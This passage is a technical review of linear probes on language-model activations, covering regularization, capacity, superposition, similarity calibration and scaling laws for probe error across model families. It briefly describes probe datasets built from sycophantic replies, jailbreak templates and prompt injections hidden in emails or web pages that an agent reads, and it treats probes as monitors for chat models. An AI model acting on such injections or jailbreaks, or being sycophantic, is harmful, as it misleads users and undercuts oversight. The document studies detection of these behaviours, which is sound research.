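When a probe can separate its training examples perfectly, logistic regression has no best solution, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss. If a training example has a score of 2 on the correct side, its loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.127. Doubling all the weights raises the score to 4 and lowers the loss to about 0.018, and the weights can keep growing without limit. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find in *RAPTOR* that activations are often nearly separable, because probing datasets frequently have no more examples than the model has dimensions. A ridge penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, gives the fit a finite solution.

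The strength of the penalty also affects what a probe finds. Gao and colleagues compared a penalty tuned on validation data with one fixed in advance, on six models and six datasets. Tuning raised test accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.08 percentage points. It also made the probe's direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the examples and refitted the probe, the median similarity between directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without.

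On their hate-speech dataset, HateXplain, the choice of penalty changed the apparent effect of model size:

| Model | Best-layer accuracy, fixed penalty | Best-layer accuracy, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.3% | 75.9% |

With the fixed penalty, hate speech appears to become harder to detect as the models grow, but with the tuned penalty it becomes slightly easier. The models and examples are the same, so the decline comes from the probe. The decline was not general, since the average over all six datasets rose with size under both penalties. Still, using one penalty for every model can distort a comparison across sizes, even though it seems more controlled.

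### Activations do not fill all their dimensions

Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position, which may not be true of real activations. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the count to data made up of lower-dimensional pieces. They define capacity as the number of points beyond which a classifier can no longer separate most labellings. For a hyperplane through the origin, Cover's capacity is twice the number of dimensions of the whole space, while theirs is twice the number that each piece of the data spans, or twice the smallest such number if the pieces differ. If activations in a model of width 5,120 all lay in one 100-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be 200 points instead of 10,240.

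The number of dimensions that activations use varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, needed to explain 50% to 90% of their variance. In the middle layers of some models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, one or two components were enough. Others, such as Llama 3 8B, needed hundreds at every depth. The models that needed few components tended to have a few extremely large activation values. The largest value in Qwen2.5 1.5B was around 8,000, while values in Llama 3 8B peaked at 30 to 40, in the final layers.

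Putting these small numbers straight into Cover's formula would understate the capacity of an unpenalised probe, because low-variance directions still count towards it. If an entry of the activation shrinks a thousandfold, the probe can multiply that entry's weight by a thousand and separate the same labellings as before. A ridge penalty discourages such large weights, so a penalised probe depends more on the high-variance directions, unless the researcher first rescales every entry to the same variance, as Gao and colleagues do. Width therefore gives only an upper limit on a probe's usable freedom, which can differ considerably between two models of equal width.

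### Too few examples

The opposite error is to miss a property that the model does represent. A wider model gives the probe more weights to estimate, and with too little data the estimates are poor. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looked for representations of a model's upcoming choices, included a control probe to check that its method was sensitive enough. The activations had 5,376 dimensions, and the control probe scored 0.394 with about 218 training examples, 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. All three training sets had far fewer examples than the activations had dimensions, so by Cover's result a linear probe could fit any yes-or-no labelling of each set if the points were in general position. A perfect fit to the training data therefore would not have shown whether the smallest set was adequate.

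Carmichael allows for width by setting the budget in examples per dimension, the number of training tokens divided by the width. The standard budget was 350. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, Carmichael tried seven budgets from 150 to 1,000, and the score stayed between 0.145 and 0.153 up to 450 before rising sharply. These scores are partial correlations, with a detection limit of 0.15. Multiplying each budget by the width gives the number of tokens:

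| Model | Width | Examples per dimension | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 150 | 134,400 | about 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 450 | 403,200 | about 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 600 | 537,600 | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 800 | 716,800 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 1,000 | 896,000 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 68 | 348,160 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5,120 | 350 | 1,792,000 | 0.214 |
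| Pythia 160M | 768 | 350 | 268,800 | 0.382 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 350 | 358,400 | 0.105 |

At the standard budget, Carmichael would have concluded that Qwen2.5 0.5B had almost no signal. Refitting the probe from other random starting points would not have revealed the problem. The standard deviation across probe seeds was only 0.005 at 150 examples per dimension, compared with 0.020 at 600. All the seeds use the same training tokens, so their scores can be similar even when more data would change them. The score was still rising at 1,000 examples per dimension, so 0.215 probably understates what a linear probe could reach on this model.

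The sudden rise after 450 is odd, because a probe usually improves gradually as data accumulates. One possible cause of part of the improvement is the number of training steps, which may have grown with the data. Carmichael's standard settings are 20 passes through the data in batches of 4,096. If the sweep used them, the probe took about 660 training steps at the smallest budget and 4,380 at the largest. Running the small budgets for more passes would separate the effect of extra steps from that of extra examples.

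The table also shows that no single number of examples per dimension is enough for every model. Qwen2.5 14B reached 0.194 with 68 examples per dimension, while Qwen2.5 0.5B was still around 0.15 with 450. The 14B model also had fewer tokens in total, so the token count doesn't explain the difference. Carmichael infers that models narrower than about 1,000 dimensions need more data per dimension, but Pythia 160M is narrower than Qwen2.5 0.5B and scored well with 350. The amount of data needed seems to depend on the model, so it has to be measured for each one.

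This leaves some doubt about Pythia 410M. Carmichael argues that a lack of data can't explain its low score, because the low-scoring models stay low at budgets well above the range where detection becomes possible. That is true of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, at least for the total budget, which was over a million tokens. But Pythia 410M was tested with 358,400 tokens, fewer than the 403,200 at which detection still failed on Qwen2.5 0.5B, and its budget per dimension was also lower. Carmichael doesn't report a run with a larger budget on Pythia 410M. A run at 1,000 tokens per dimension would need about a million tokens and fit only 1,025 numbers, so it would settle the question with little compute.

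A shortage of data is still not the most likely explanation. Pythia 1.4B, which has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia 410M, also scored low, with 716,800 tokens. Pythia 1B scored well with the same width and number of tokens as Pythia 1.4B, so neither factor by itself explains the difference between those two models.

For some properties, width makes little difference. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained linear probes on Pythia models to tell singular words from plural ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.919 at width 512 and 0.926 at width 768. Width was a bigger problem for a more flexible probe that also used the product of every pair of entries in the activation vector. At width 512, that probe had 131,841 parameters and took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for the linear probe, and it scored slightly lower,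 at 0.917. At width 768, it would have had 296,065 parameters, too many for the study's computing budget.

### Features interfere less in wider models

Width also changes the model itself. Language models seem to represent many more features, such as words or concepts, than they have dimensions. They can do this by giving features directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied how the overlaps depend on width.

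Liu and colleagues' main evidence comes from a toy model. Its input is a list of features, most of which are zero in any one example. The model compresses the list into m dimensions, far fewer than the number of features, and then tries to reconstruct it. Liu and colleagues found two regimes. Under weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features and drops the rest. Under strong superposition, it represents all of them, and its error comes mainly from overlaps between their directions. If many unit vectors share m dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of about √(1/m) or more. They found typical overlaps of about this size among the toy model's most strongly represented features, so the squared overlap falls in proportion to 1/m.

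Suppose a probe reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The feature contributes 1 when it is active. If 50 other features are also active at strength 1, and their overlaps with that direction have random signs, they add noise of about √(50/d), where d is the model's width. That is 0.31 at width 512 and 0.10 at width 5,120. A trained probe can get below these values by tilting away from the features that interfere most. Still, the drop in noise is a reason to expect probe scores to improve with width, even when both models represent the feature.

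A narrow model may also lack a feature altogether. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same kind of toy model and finds a critical width below which only some features have directions of appreciable size. Above that width, all features do, and the model's error falls in inverse proportion to width. If real models behave the same way, a probe for a rare property could fail on a small model because the model doesn't represent the property. In models wide enough to represent it, the probe might improve only gradually with width.

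There is less evidence from real language models. Liu and colleagues examined four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that converts the final activation into next-token scores. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

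Neither result is specific to superposition of the features that probes look for. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so an output head with randomly spread directions would show the same trend. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement in loss comes from depth, because wider models are usually deeper too and their toy model has no transformer layers. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that the measurements support one reading of the output head but do not identify what drives loss in the rest of the network. A probe for false statements reads middle layers, and its target is not a token. Reduced interference is a plausible way for width to affect probes, but these experiments did not test it.

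### Do models of different widths learn the same features?

If a wider model learned different features from a narrower one, we would have little reason to expect a probe result to carry over. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks that differed only in width, including transformers on Wikipedia and web text. They used maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for scaling the initial weights and the learning rate with width. These rules keep the network learning features at any width, whereas under some other schemes the features of a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values.

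Vyas and colleagues compared the networks using tables that have the same size at every width, such as how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs, or how much each token attends to each earlier one. As width grew, these tables approached those of the widest network. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the attention patterns became nearly identical. Predictions for individual test tokens also converged.

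Networks of different widths matched early in training, but the narrower ones later fell behind. The width needed for agreement grew with training time and task difficulty. A width of 128 was enough for a simple image task, but transformers needed a width of around 4,000 for a single pass through the Wikipedia text. That dataset has about 100 million tokens, while the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion, so even a width of 4,000 may be far too small for full agreement between Pythia models. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks did not close the gap with wider ones, so random variation between training runs was not the only cause.

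Vyas and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain how linear probes behave, but they did not fit probes to test this. They also kept the number of heads in their transformers fixed, whereas model families like Pythia change depth and the number of heads along with width. The study is therefore evidence that width alone need not change which features a network learns, but weaker evidence that two released models of different sizes learn the same features.

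### Calibrating similarity between models

More recent studies have compared released models directly, often with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Linear CKA builds a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs in each model, then measures how well the two tables agree. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical except for a scale factor. Researchers hope that a high score shows that two models represent the inputs in the same way.

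*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these scores rise with width even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. When there are many dimensions and few inputs, each input's activations are nearly perpendicular to those of every other input. Both tables then have large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so they look alike. For independent random activations of width d on n inputs, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.33 at width 512 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Vyas and colleagues used CKA as one of their measures, so this effect could explain part of its rise with width, though their comparisons of attention patterns and predictions do not depend on CKA.

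Gröger and colleagues correct for this by measuring what the score would be with no relationship. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairing, in which row i of both sets of activations comes from the same input.
2. Shuffle the rows of one set, so that each input is paired with a random other one, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 191st smallest of the 201 as the threshold τ. If there is no relationship, the real score exceeds τ at most 5% of the time.
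4. Set the calibrated score to zero if s is at or below τ. Otherwise rescale it so that a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

Shuffling leaves the width, the number of inputs and the spread of the activations unchanged, so the threshold includes their effects. For example, a hypothetical comparison at width 512 might have a raw score of 0.50, and one at width 4,096 a raw score of 0.85. If the thresholds are close to the baselines above, 0.33 and 0.80, the calibrated scores are 0.17/0.67 and 0.05/0.20, both about 0.25.

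Depth inflates the scores in another way. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 36-layer models give 1,296, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the highest score does not correct for this. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all the layers of a model, recompute the score for every pair, and record the highest. They repeat this with different shuffles and use the recorded scores to set the threshold.

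One study applied a calibration method to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. Earlier work had found that more capable language models are more similar to vision models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA, a similarity measure, and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This measure takes the 10 inputs closest to a given input in each model and counts how many the two lists share. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width. The more capable language models therefore matched the vision models better on which inputs are close together, but there was little evidence that they matched on the distances.

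These comparisons pair language models with vision models, so they don't directly measure how similar two language models of different widths are. Even a high calibrated score would not guarantee that a probe works equally well on both models, because a property can lie along a direction that contributes little to distances or neighbours, as Carmichael's error signal does on GPT-2.

Researchers can apply the correction for depth to probes almost unchanged. A best-layer probe score is also the highest of many, and a 36-layer model has three times as many layers to choose from as a 12-layer one. To measure how much the search adds to the score, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the labels, refit the probe at every layer, and record the best score. Carmichael ran shuffled-label tests only at single layers, but the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in each model tested,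 so choosing among them could have inflated the scores by no more than that.

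## Do probe scores improve predictably as models get larger?

The toy models in the previous section suggest that features interfere less in wider models, so probes should work better on larger ones. According to Wu and Wei, Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) found some early evidence for this, with linear probes for places and dates working better on larger Llama 2 models. But it compared only three sizes from one family, too few to tell whether scores improve predictably. Wu and Wei probed 20 base models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Base models have not had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

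### Datasets with room for improvement

A larger model can't raise a probe score much when it is already near the maximum. Wu and Wei ran into this problem with publicly available safety datasets. On 14 of them, they trained a classifier without a language model, using only which words and word pairs each text contained. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On half of these datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labelled examples. All 14 had fewer than 100,000 training examples, so they also couldn't be used to test how probes perform when labels are plentiful.

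Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label. Each dataset has up to a million training examples.

| Dataset | What the two texts share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A statement about the same subject | Whether the statement is true |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a user | Whether the user's claim is false |
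| Policy violation | A piece of content to moderate | Whether the rule shown with it is one the content breaks |
| General harm | Most of the wording of a request | The words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | A jailbreak template or a simple code | Whether the request inside is harmful |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or other data that an AI agent reads | Whether the request hidden inside is harmful |

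For example, in one text of a general-harm pair, a user asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes. In the other text, the user asks the same question about stage money.

Minimal pairs reduce the clues in the wording but do not remove them all. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the general-harm pairs and often used "never" in the harmful requests. Wu and Wei had later pairs reverse such imbalances, then edited many of the remaining ones. Of about 523,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 7,377. Wu and Wei also ran no control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's. The remaining clues are the same for every model, so they would explain an improvement with size only if larger models represent them more clearly.

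Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on every model, using ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and averaging three runs each time. The last-token probe is the linear probe from the first section, which reads one layer at the end of the prompt. The other, CC++, reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5 7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

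### Error and model size

On the truth dataset with a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 on Qwen2.5 72B. The errors of the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a power law:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

The fitted curve predicts the error as A·N^(−α), where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. A is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and α determines how quickly the error falls as size increases. The best fit has A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so each doubling of model size multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. Every model was within 0.012 of the curve.

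This regularity is hard to see in a plot of AUROC, which can appear to level off even when each doubling still cuts the error by the same proportion. A cut of about 14% raises AUROC by 0.025 when the error starts at 0.18, but by only 0.009 when it starts at 0.065.

The power law has no lower limit, so it predicts an error of almost zero for a large enough model. Wu and Wei also tried formulas with a constant minimum error, and the best-fitting minimum was never above 0.002. Wrong labels should stop the error from falling at some point, but there is little sign of that up to 72 billion parameters.

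### Error and the number of labels

A second formula adds the number of labels, D:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + r\,(0.5 - E(N)), \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

With no labels, the probe is guessing and its error is 0.5. As labels are added, the error falls towards E(N), the lowest the probe can reach on that model. The factor r is the fraction of the gap between 0.5 and E(N) that remains. On Qwen2.5, the fitted value of B is 3,400, so on a model with one billion parameters, 3,400 labels close half the gap. Because the formula multiplies D by √N, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same fraction of the gap.

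For Qwen2.5 7B, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels, the calculation is

$$E(N) = 0.15 \times 7.6^{-0.22} \approx 0.096$$

$$r = \frac{3{,}400}{3{,}400 + 10{,}000 \times 2.76} \approx 0.11$$

$$E(N, D) \approx 0.096 + (0.5 - 0.096) \times 0.11 \approx 0.14$$

The measured error was higher. The probe reached an error of 0.20 at about 6,200 labels and 0.15 only at about 16,000, so its error at 10,000 was between the two. CC++ also does worse than predicted on Qwen2.5 32B. To reach an error of 0.20, it needed about twice as many labels on the 7B model as on the 3B, and about twice as many on the 32B as on the 14B. The last-token probe shows no such reversals in the number of labels it needs to get halfway to its lowest error, so the reversals may have more to do with CC++ than with the models.

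For Qwen2.5 on the truth dataset, the formula had a root-mean-square error of 0.030 and a maximum error of 0.115 across all model sizes and label counts. It was less accurate on general harm and prompt injection, where probe error fell more gradually as labels were added. Adding one more constant to control the steepness of that decline cut the formula's root-mean-square error from 0.040 to 0.012 on general harm and from 0.045 to 0.015 on prompt injection.

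The square root is also a compromise between model families. It comes from the Qwen2.5 models on the truth dataset, where the best-fitting exponent of N was 0.51. In the other four families, the best exponent for the same probe and dataset ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. Fitting a single exponent to all five families gave 0.47, and using 0.5 instead made the fit no worse.

Larger models need fewer labels, which is surprising because their greater width gives the probe more weights to estimate. The last-token probe has 896 weights on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 8,192 on Qwen2.5 72B, but the number of labels that took it halfway to its lowest error fell from 1,788 to 15. The larger models seem to separate true from false statements so much more clearly that the probe needs fewer labels despite its extra weights.

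### Families and tasks

The size law holds in all five families, but with different constants. These are the results for CC++ on the truth dataset:

| Family | Number of sizes | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error multiplied by, per doubling | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 404 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 | 1,252 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 3,427 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 | 2,848 |
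| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 1,449 |

Each doubling in model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in the Ministral 3 family. At these rates, halving the error would take a model about 5.5 times as large in the Qwen3.5 family and almost 800 times as large in the Ministral 3 family.

However, the Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 slopes are uncertain because these families cover a narrow range of sizes. The OLMo 3 line has only two points, so it would fit perfectly whatever their values. Wu and Wei show how much a narrow range can affect the slope by fitting the law to parts of the Qwen2.5 family. With two neighbouring sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one case the larger model had the higher error. With four neighbouring sizes, α ranged from 0.17 to 0.25. The slopes for Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 fall within the range of Qwen2.5 fits that span a similar ratio of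 sizes, so these two families may not differ from Qwen2.5. The steeper slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 fall outside that range.

Model families also differ in probe error at the same size. At 8 billion parameters, the fitted curves give an error of about 0.057 for Qwen3.5 and 0.106 for OLMo 3. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a difference that large would require a model roughly 17 times the size. Size is therefore a poor predictor of a model's probe error unless other models in its family have been measured.

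The slope also depends on the task. In the Qwen2.5 family, each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.75 on general harm and sycophancy, and by 0.86 to 0.89 on the other four datasets. Policy violation had the shallowest slope and the noisiest labels, which came from a mix of human votes, listed categories and language-model judges. The most robust of these results is that the fitted error fell with size for both kinds of probe in all 30 combinations of dataset and family. The rate of improvement was much less consistent, ranging from a factor of about 0.65 per doubling to 0.97 for CC++.

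### Predicting the next size up

Wu and Wei fitted the law to at least three of a family's smallest models and used it to predict the probe error on the next size up, which they left out of the fit. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When they instead extended a straight line through the errors of the two largest models in the fit, with size on a log scale, 54% of the predictions were within 0.02.

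Models of similar size often have similar errors, so assuming the error stays the same from one model to the next can predict it fairly well. Under that assumption, 49% of predictions were within 25% of the measured error, compared with 72% for the law. The law's advantage was clearer over larger jumps in model size. From the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no change.

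These figures apply to probes trained on very large numbers of labels. When Wu and Wei predicted the next model's error at every number of labels from 32 up, only 47% of the predictions were within 0.02. A developer with a few thousand labels should therefore expect less accurate predictions than the 72% figure suggests. A miss of 0.02 is also large when the error being predicted is only 0.06.

The laws can still help with decisions that don't need precise predictions, such as whether to lower the error by collecting more labels or by moving to a larger model. Wu and Wei compared these options by multiplying parameters by labels, and considered 45 cases in which this product was at least twice as large for one option as for the other. The laws correctly predicted which option had the smaller product in 33 cases. A simpler rule, moving to the larger model once extra labels stop helping, was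 correct in 26.

Another decision is which probe to use, since the last-token probe does better with few labels and CC++ does better with many. The laws fitted to the smaller Qwen2.5 models predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels on Qwen2.5 32B. The measured crossover was at 9,100.

Laws fitted to base models do not directly predict probe error on chat models, which developers usually need to monitor. In all 56 measurements on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the last-token probe had a lower error than the base-model laws predicted, by 0.084 on average. The error still fell with size at a similar rate (α was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models), so the approach seems to work if developers refit the laws on chat models. Wu and Wei have tested this only for the last-token probe on the truth dataset.

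### Grammar, difficulty and memory for context

Other properties also become easier to read in larger models, but less regularly. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and used the result as the probe's direction. They fitted the probe on 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 datasets of minimal pairs. Each dataset covers one type of grammatical error, such as "these dogs likes to jump".

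Li and Kim counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly above that of probes with shuffled labels, and at least five percentage points higher. The share of the 67 datasets on which probes succeeded ranged from 13.4% for Pythia 14M to 94.0% for Qwen3 14B. For every model except Pythia 14M, probes succeeded on at least 27 datasets.

A 94% success rate does not mean the probe was 94% accurate. In a later experiment on the five models with the strongest signals, average accuracy on English was 66.6%. Counting successes can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. If shuffled labels give 50%, a probe that scores 54% on every dataset would have a success rate of zero, while one that scores 56% could succeed on all of them.

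Model size was the best predictor of success, but other factors also mattered. In another experiment, Li and Kim fitted a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested each probe on all 40. Model size accounted for 59% of the variance in success rates when they read the activation at the end of the sentence. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest success rate, although the set included several larger models.

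Li and Kim always read the final layer, which may exaggerate the effect of size. Wu and Wei found that the best layer for truth was 64% to 80% of the way up in every Qwen2.5 model. Using the final layer instead raised the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 on the 72B model. If the same is true of grammaticality, part of the improvement with size comes from reading a layer that suits small models badly.

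Sentence probability does not explain the result. Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so the probe might have detected probability instead of grammaticality. Li and Kim therefore refitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and its average accuracy dropped by no more than 3.2 percentage points on any model.

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted a power law to probe scores a year before Wu and Wei. They used activations from 60 models to predict the difficulty of maths and programming problems, and measured the gap between the probe's rank correlation and a perfect 1. Doubling the model size shrank this gap by only 4% for programming problems, 3% for competition maths and 1% for school maths. Size also explained less of the variation, with an R² of 0.40 for competition maths and 0.12 for school maths.

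These slopes may be shallow for several reasons. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted one line through models from many families, so differences between families could obscure the effect of size. They also had only 500 questions per dataset. Noise in the difficulty ratings would limit the highest correlation any model could reach, which flattens a curve that assumes a perfect score is possible. Such noise seems especially likely for school maths, where the ratings came from the success rates of language models, not people, and the best correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.88 for competition maths.

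The third case looks more like a jump than a steady improvement. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a prompt that assigned a task to each of six entities, followed by distracting text and a question about one of them. A probe then tried to read the right task from the middle layer. Picking one of the six at random would give an accuracy of 0.167. At the end of training, accuracy was around this level on Pythia 160M and 410M, but between 0.65 and 0.71 on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. (They excluded the 2.8B model because some of its released checkpoints were duplicates.)

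Pythia 410M has more layers than Pythia 1B but is half as wide, so a lack of layers is unlikely to explain why the probe failed on the smaller model. A bad choice of layer is also an unlikely explanation, because the probe still scored below 0.167 on Pythia 410M when Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layer using separate data.

The levelling off above 1B is less certain. If error fell as fast as Qwen2.5's truth error, a 6.9-fold increase in model size would raise accuracy from 0.65 to about 0.77, which is higher than any accuracy Ravulapalli and Chadha first observed. But when they repeated the measurement on Pythia 1.4B with new code, new trials and a layer chosen for the purpose, accuracy was 0.972. The plateau may reflect how well the middle layer works rather than a limit on what these models represent.

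### What else changes with size

None of these studies isolates the cause of the improvement, because depth, width and training can all change with size. But Wu and Wei found three pairs of models that have the same number of layers but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B. Both kinds of probe had a lower error on the larger model of each pair on all six datasets. The average drop for CC++ matched the size law's prediction from the number of parameters, so the improvement does not require extra layers.

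That leaves width as a candidate, but Wu and Wei could not separate it from the number of parameters. Over the six datasets, width and the number of parameters predicted the error on a model left out of the fit about equally well, and the number of layers predicted it less well. On truth alone, width was the better predictor. Width may also explain the √N in their label formula, since the width of Qwen2.5 models grows roughly as N^0.44. Replacing √N with a power of the width gave almost the same fit.

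The amount of training affects probe error even when model size is fixed. The last-token probe's error on OLMo 3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model. That is lower than the error on the larger OLMo 3 32B early in its training, which was 0.177 after 15,000 steps. To measure the effect of width alone, researchers would need to train models that differ only in width, as Vyas and colleagues did, and then fit probes to them.

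Larger models also learn more facts. A probe can hardly detect that a statement about an obscure person is false if the model never learned the relevant fact. The improvement on the truth dataset might therefore come from the additional facts rather than from a clearer representation of truth.

The sycophancy dataset offers a partial test, because Wu and Wei restricted it to facts that the chat version of Qwen2.5 0.5B judged correctly. On these facts, error fell even faster with size than on the truth dataset. But the small model may not have known many of these facts either. A pair passed if the model said yes to the true statement and no to the false one, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing, and only about 72,000 of the 576,000 truth pairs (12%) passed.

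Output confidence could also contribute, since Wu and Wei did not control for it. This is a serious possibility because Carmichael's scores, which do control for it, are about the same on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 14B (see the next section). However, Carmichael's probe predicts the model's errors rather than the truth of statements, so the two results do not directly conflict.

### Does a higher score mean a more capable model?

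Probe scores and capabilities both tend to improve with size, so they may rise together without one predicting the other. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested the connection on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well probes could read sentence structure from each model's activations, then checked whether this predicted the model's performance on BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

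Their main probe looks for the tree of grammatical links between the words of a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its subject. It multiplies each word's activation h by a matrix M, which training adjusts so that

$$\lVert M(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

where d_ij is the number of links between words i and j in the tree. Two words with a direct link should therefore end up a distance of 1 apart. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. Agarwal and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 sentences that already had such trees, chose the best layer for each model, and then applied it to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

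Across the 32 models, this score explained only about 5% of the variance in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). A variant that restricts the matrix explained about 4%. A third probe, which predicts the word each word depends on, explained none.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 13 types of grammatical rule separately. Probe scores significantly predicted performance on only one, the agreement between a word like "herself" and the noun it refers to. But that may be a coincidence, because a control probe designed to ignore sentence structure significantly predicted performance on another type, irregular word forms.

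Probe success was also only weakly related to model success within individual models. For four difficult BLiMP datasets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the specific link that seemed necessary to choose the right sentence. On three of them, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

With 32 models, a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. The models also have different architectures, and some needed a different method of scoring sentences, which may have added noise. A model might also represent sentence structure well without using it to choose between two sentences. Still, syntax probe scores were a very poor guide to these models' grammar.

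Li and Kim's probe targets grammaticality itself, which allows a closer comparison. They counted how often the probe gave the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair the higher score, and how often the model gave it the higher probability. On small models, the probe was right less often than the model, by up to 13.4 percentage points. On larger models, this gap shrank and sometimes reversed, and the probe led by up to 6.9 points. Probe scores therefore rose faster with size than the models' own performance, so some of the improvement in probe scores may not reflect an improvement in what the models can do.

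A model can also perform poorly when its probe score is high. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that in one set of 400 trials, the fully trained Pythia 1.4B gave the wrong task 272 times. The probe's first choice was correct in 225 of those cases.

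## Can two models of similar size give opposite probe results?

Estimating a Pythia model's probe score from slightly smaller and larger models can give a badly wrong answer. Carmichael probed all eight sizes for signs of upcoming errors and scored each probe by its rank correlation with the model's loss, after controlling for output confidence and activation norm. The 410M and 1.4B models scored 0.105 and 0.106, while the 1B model between them scored 0.246.

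### Two low-scoring sizes in Pythia

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Controlled score | Output-controlled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
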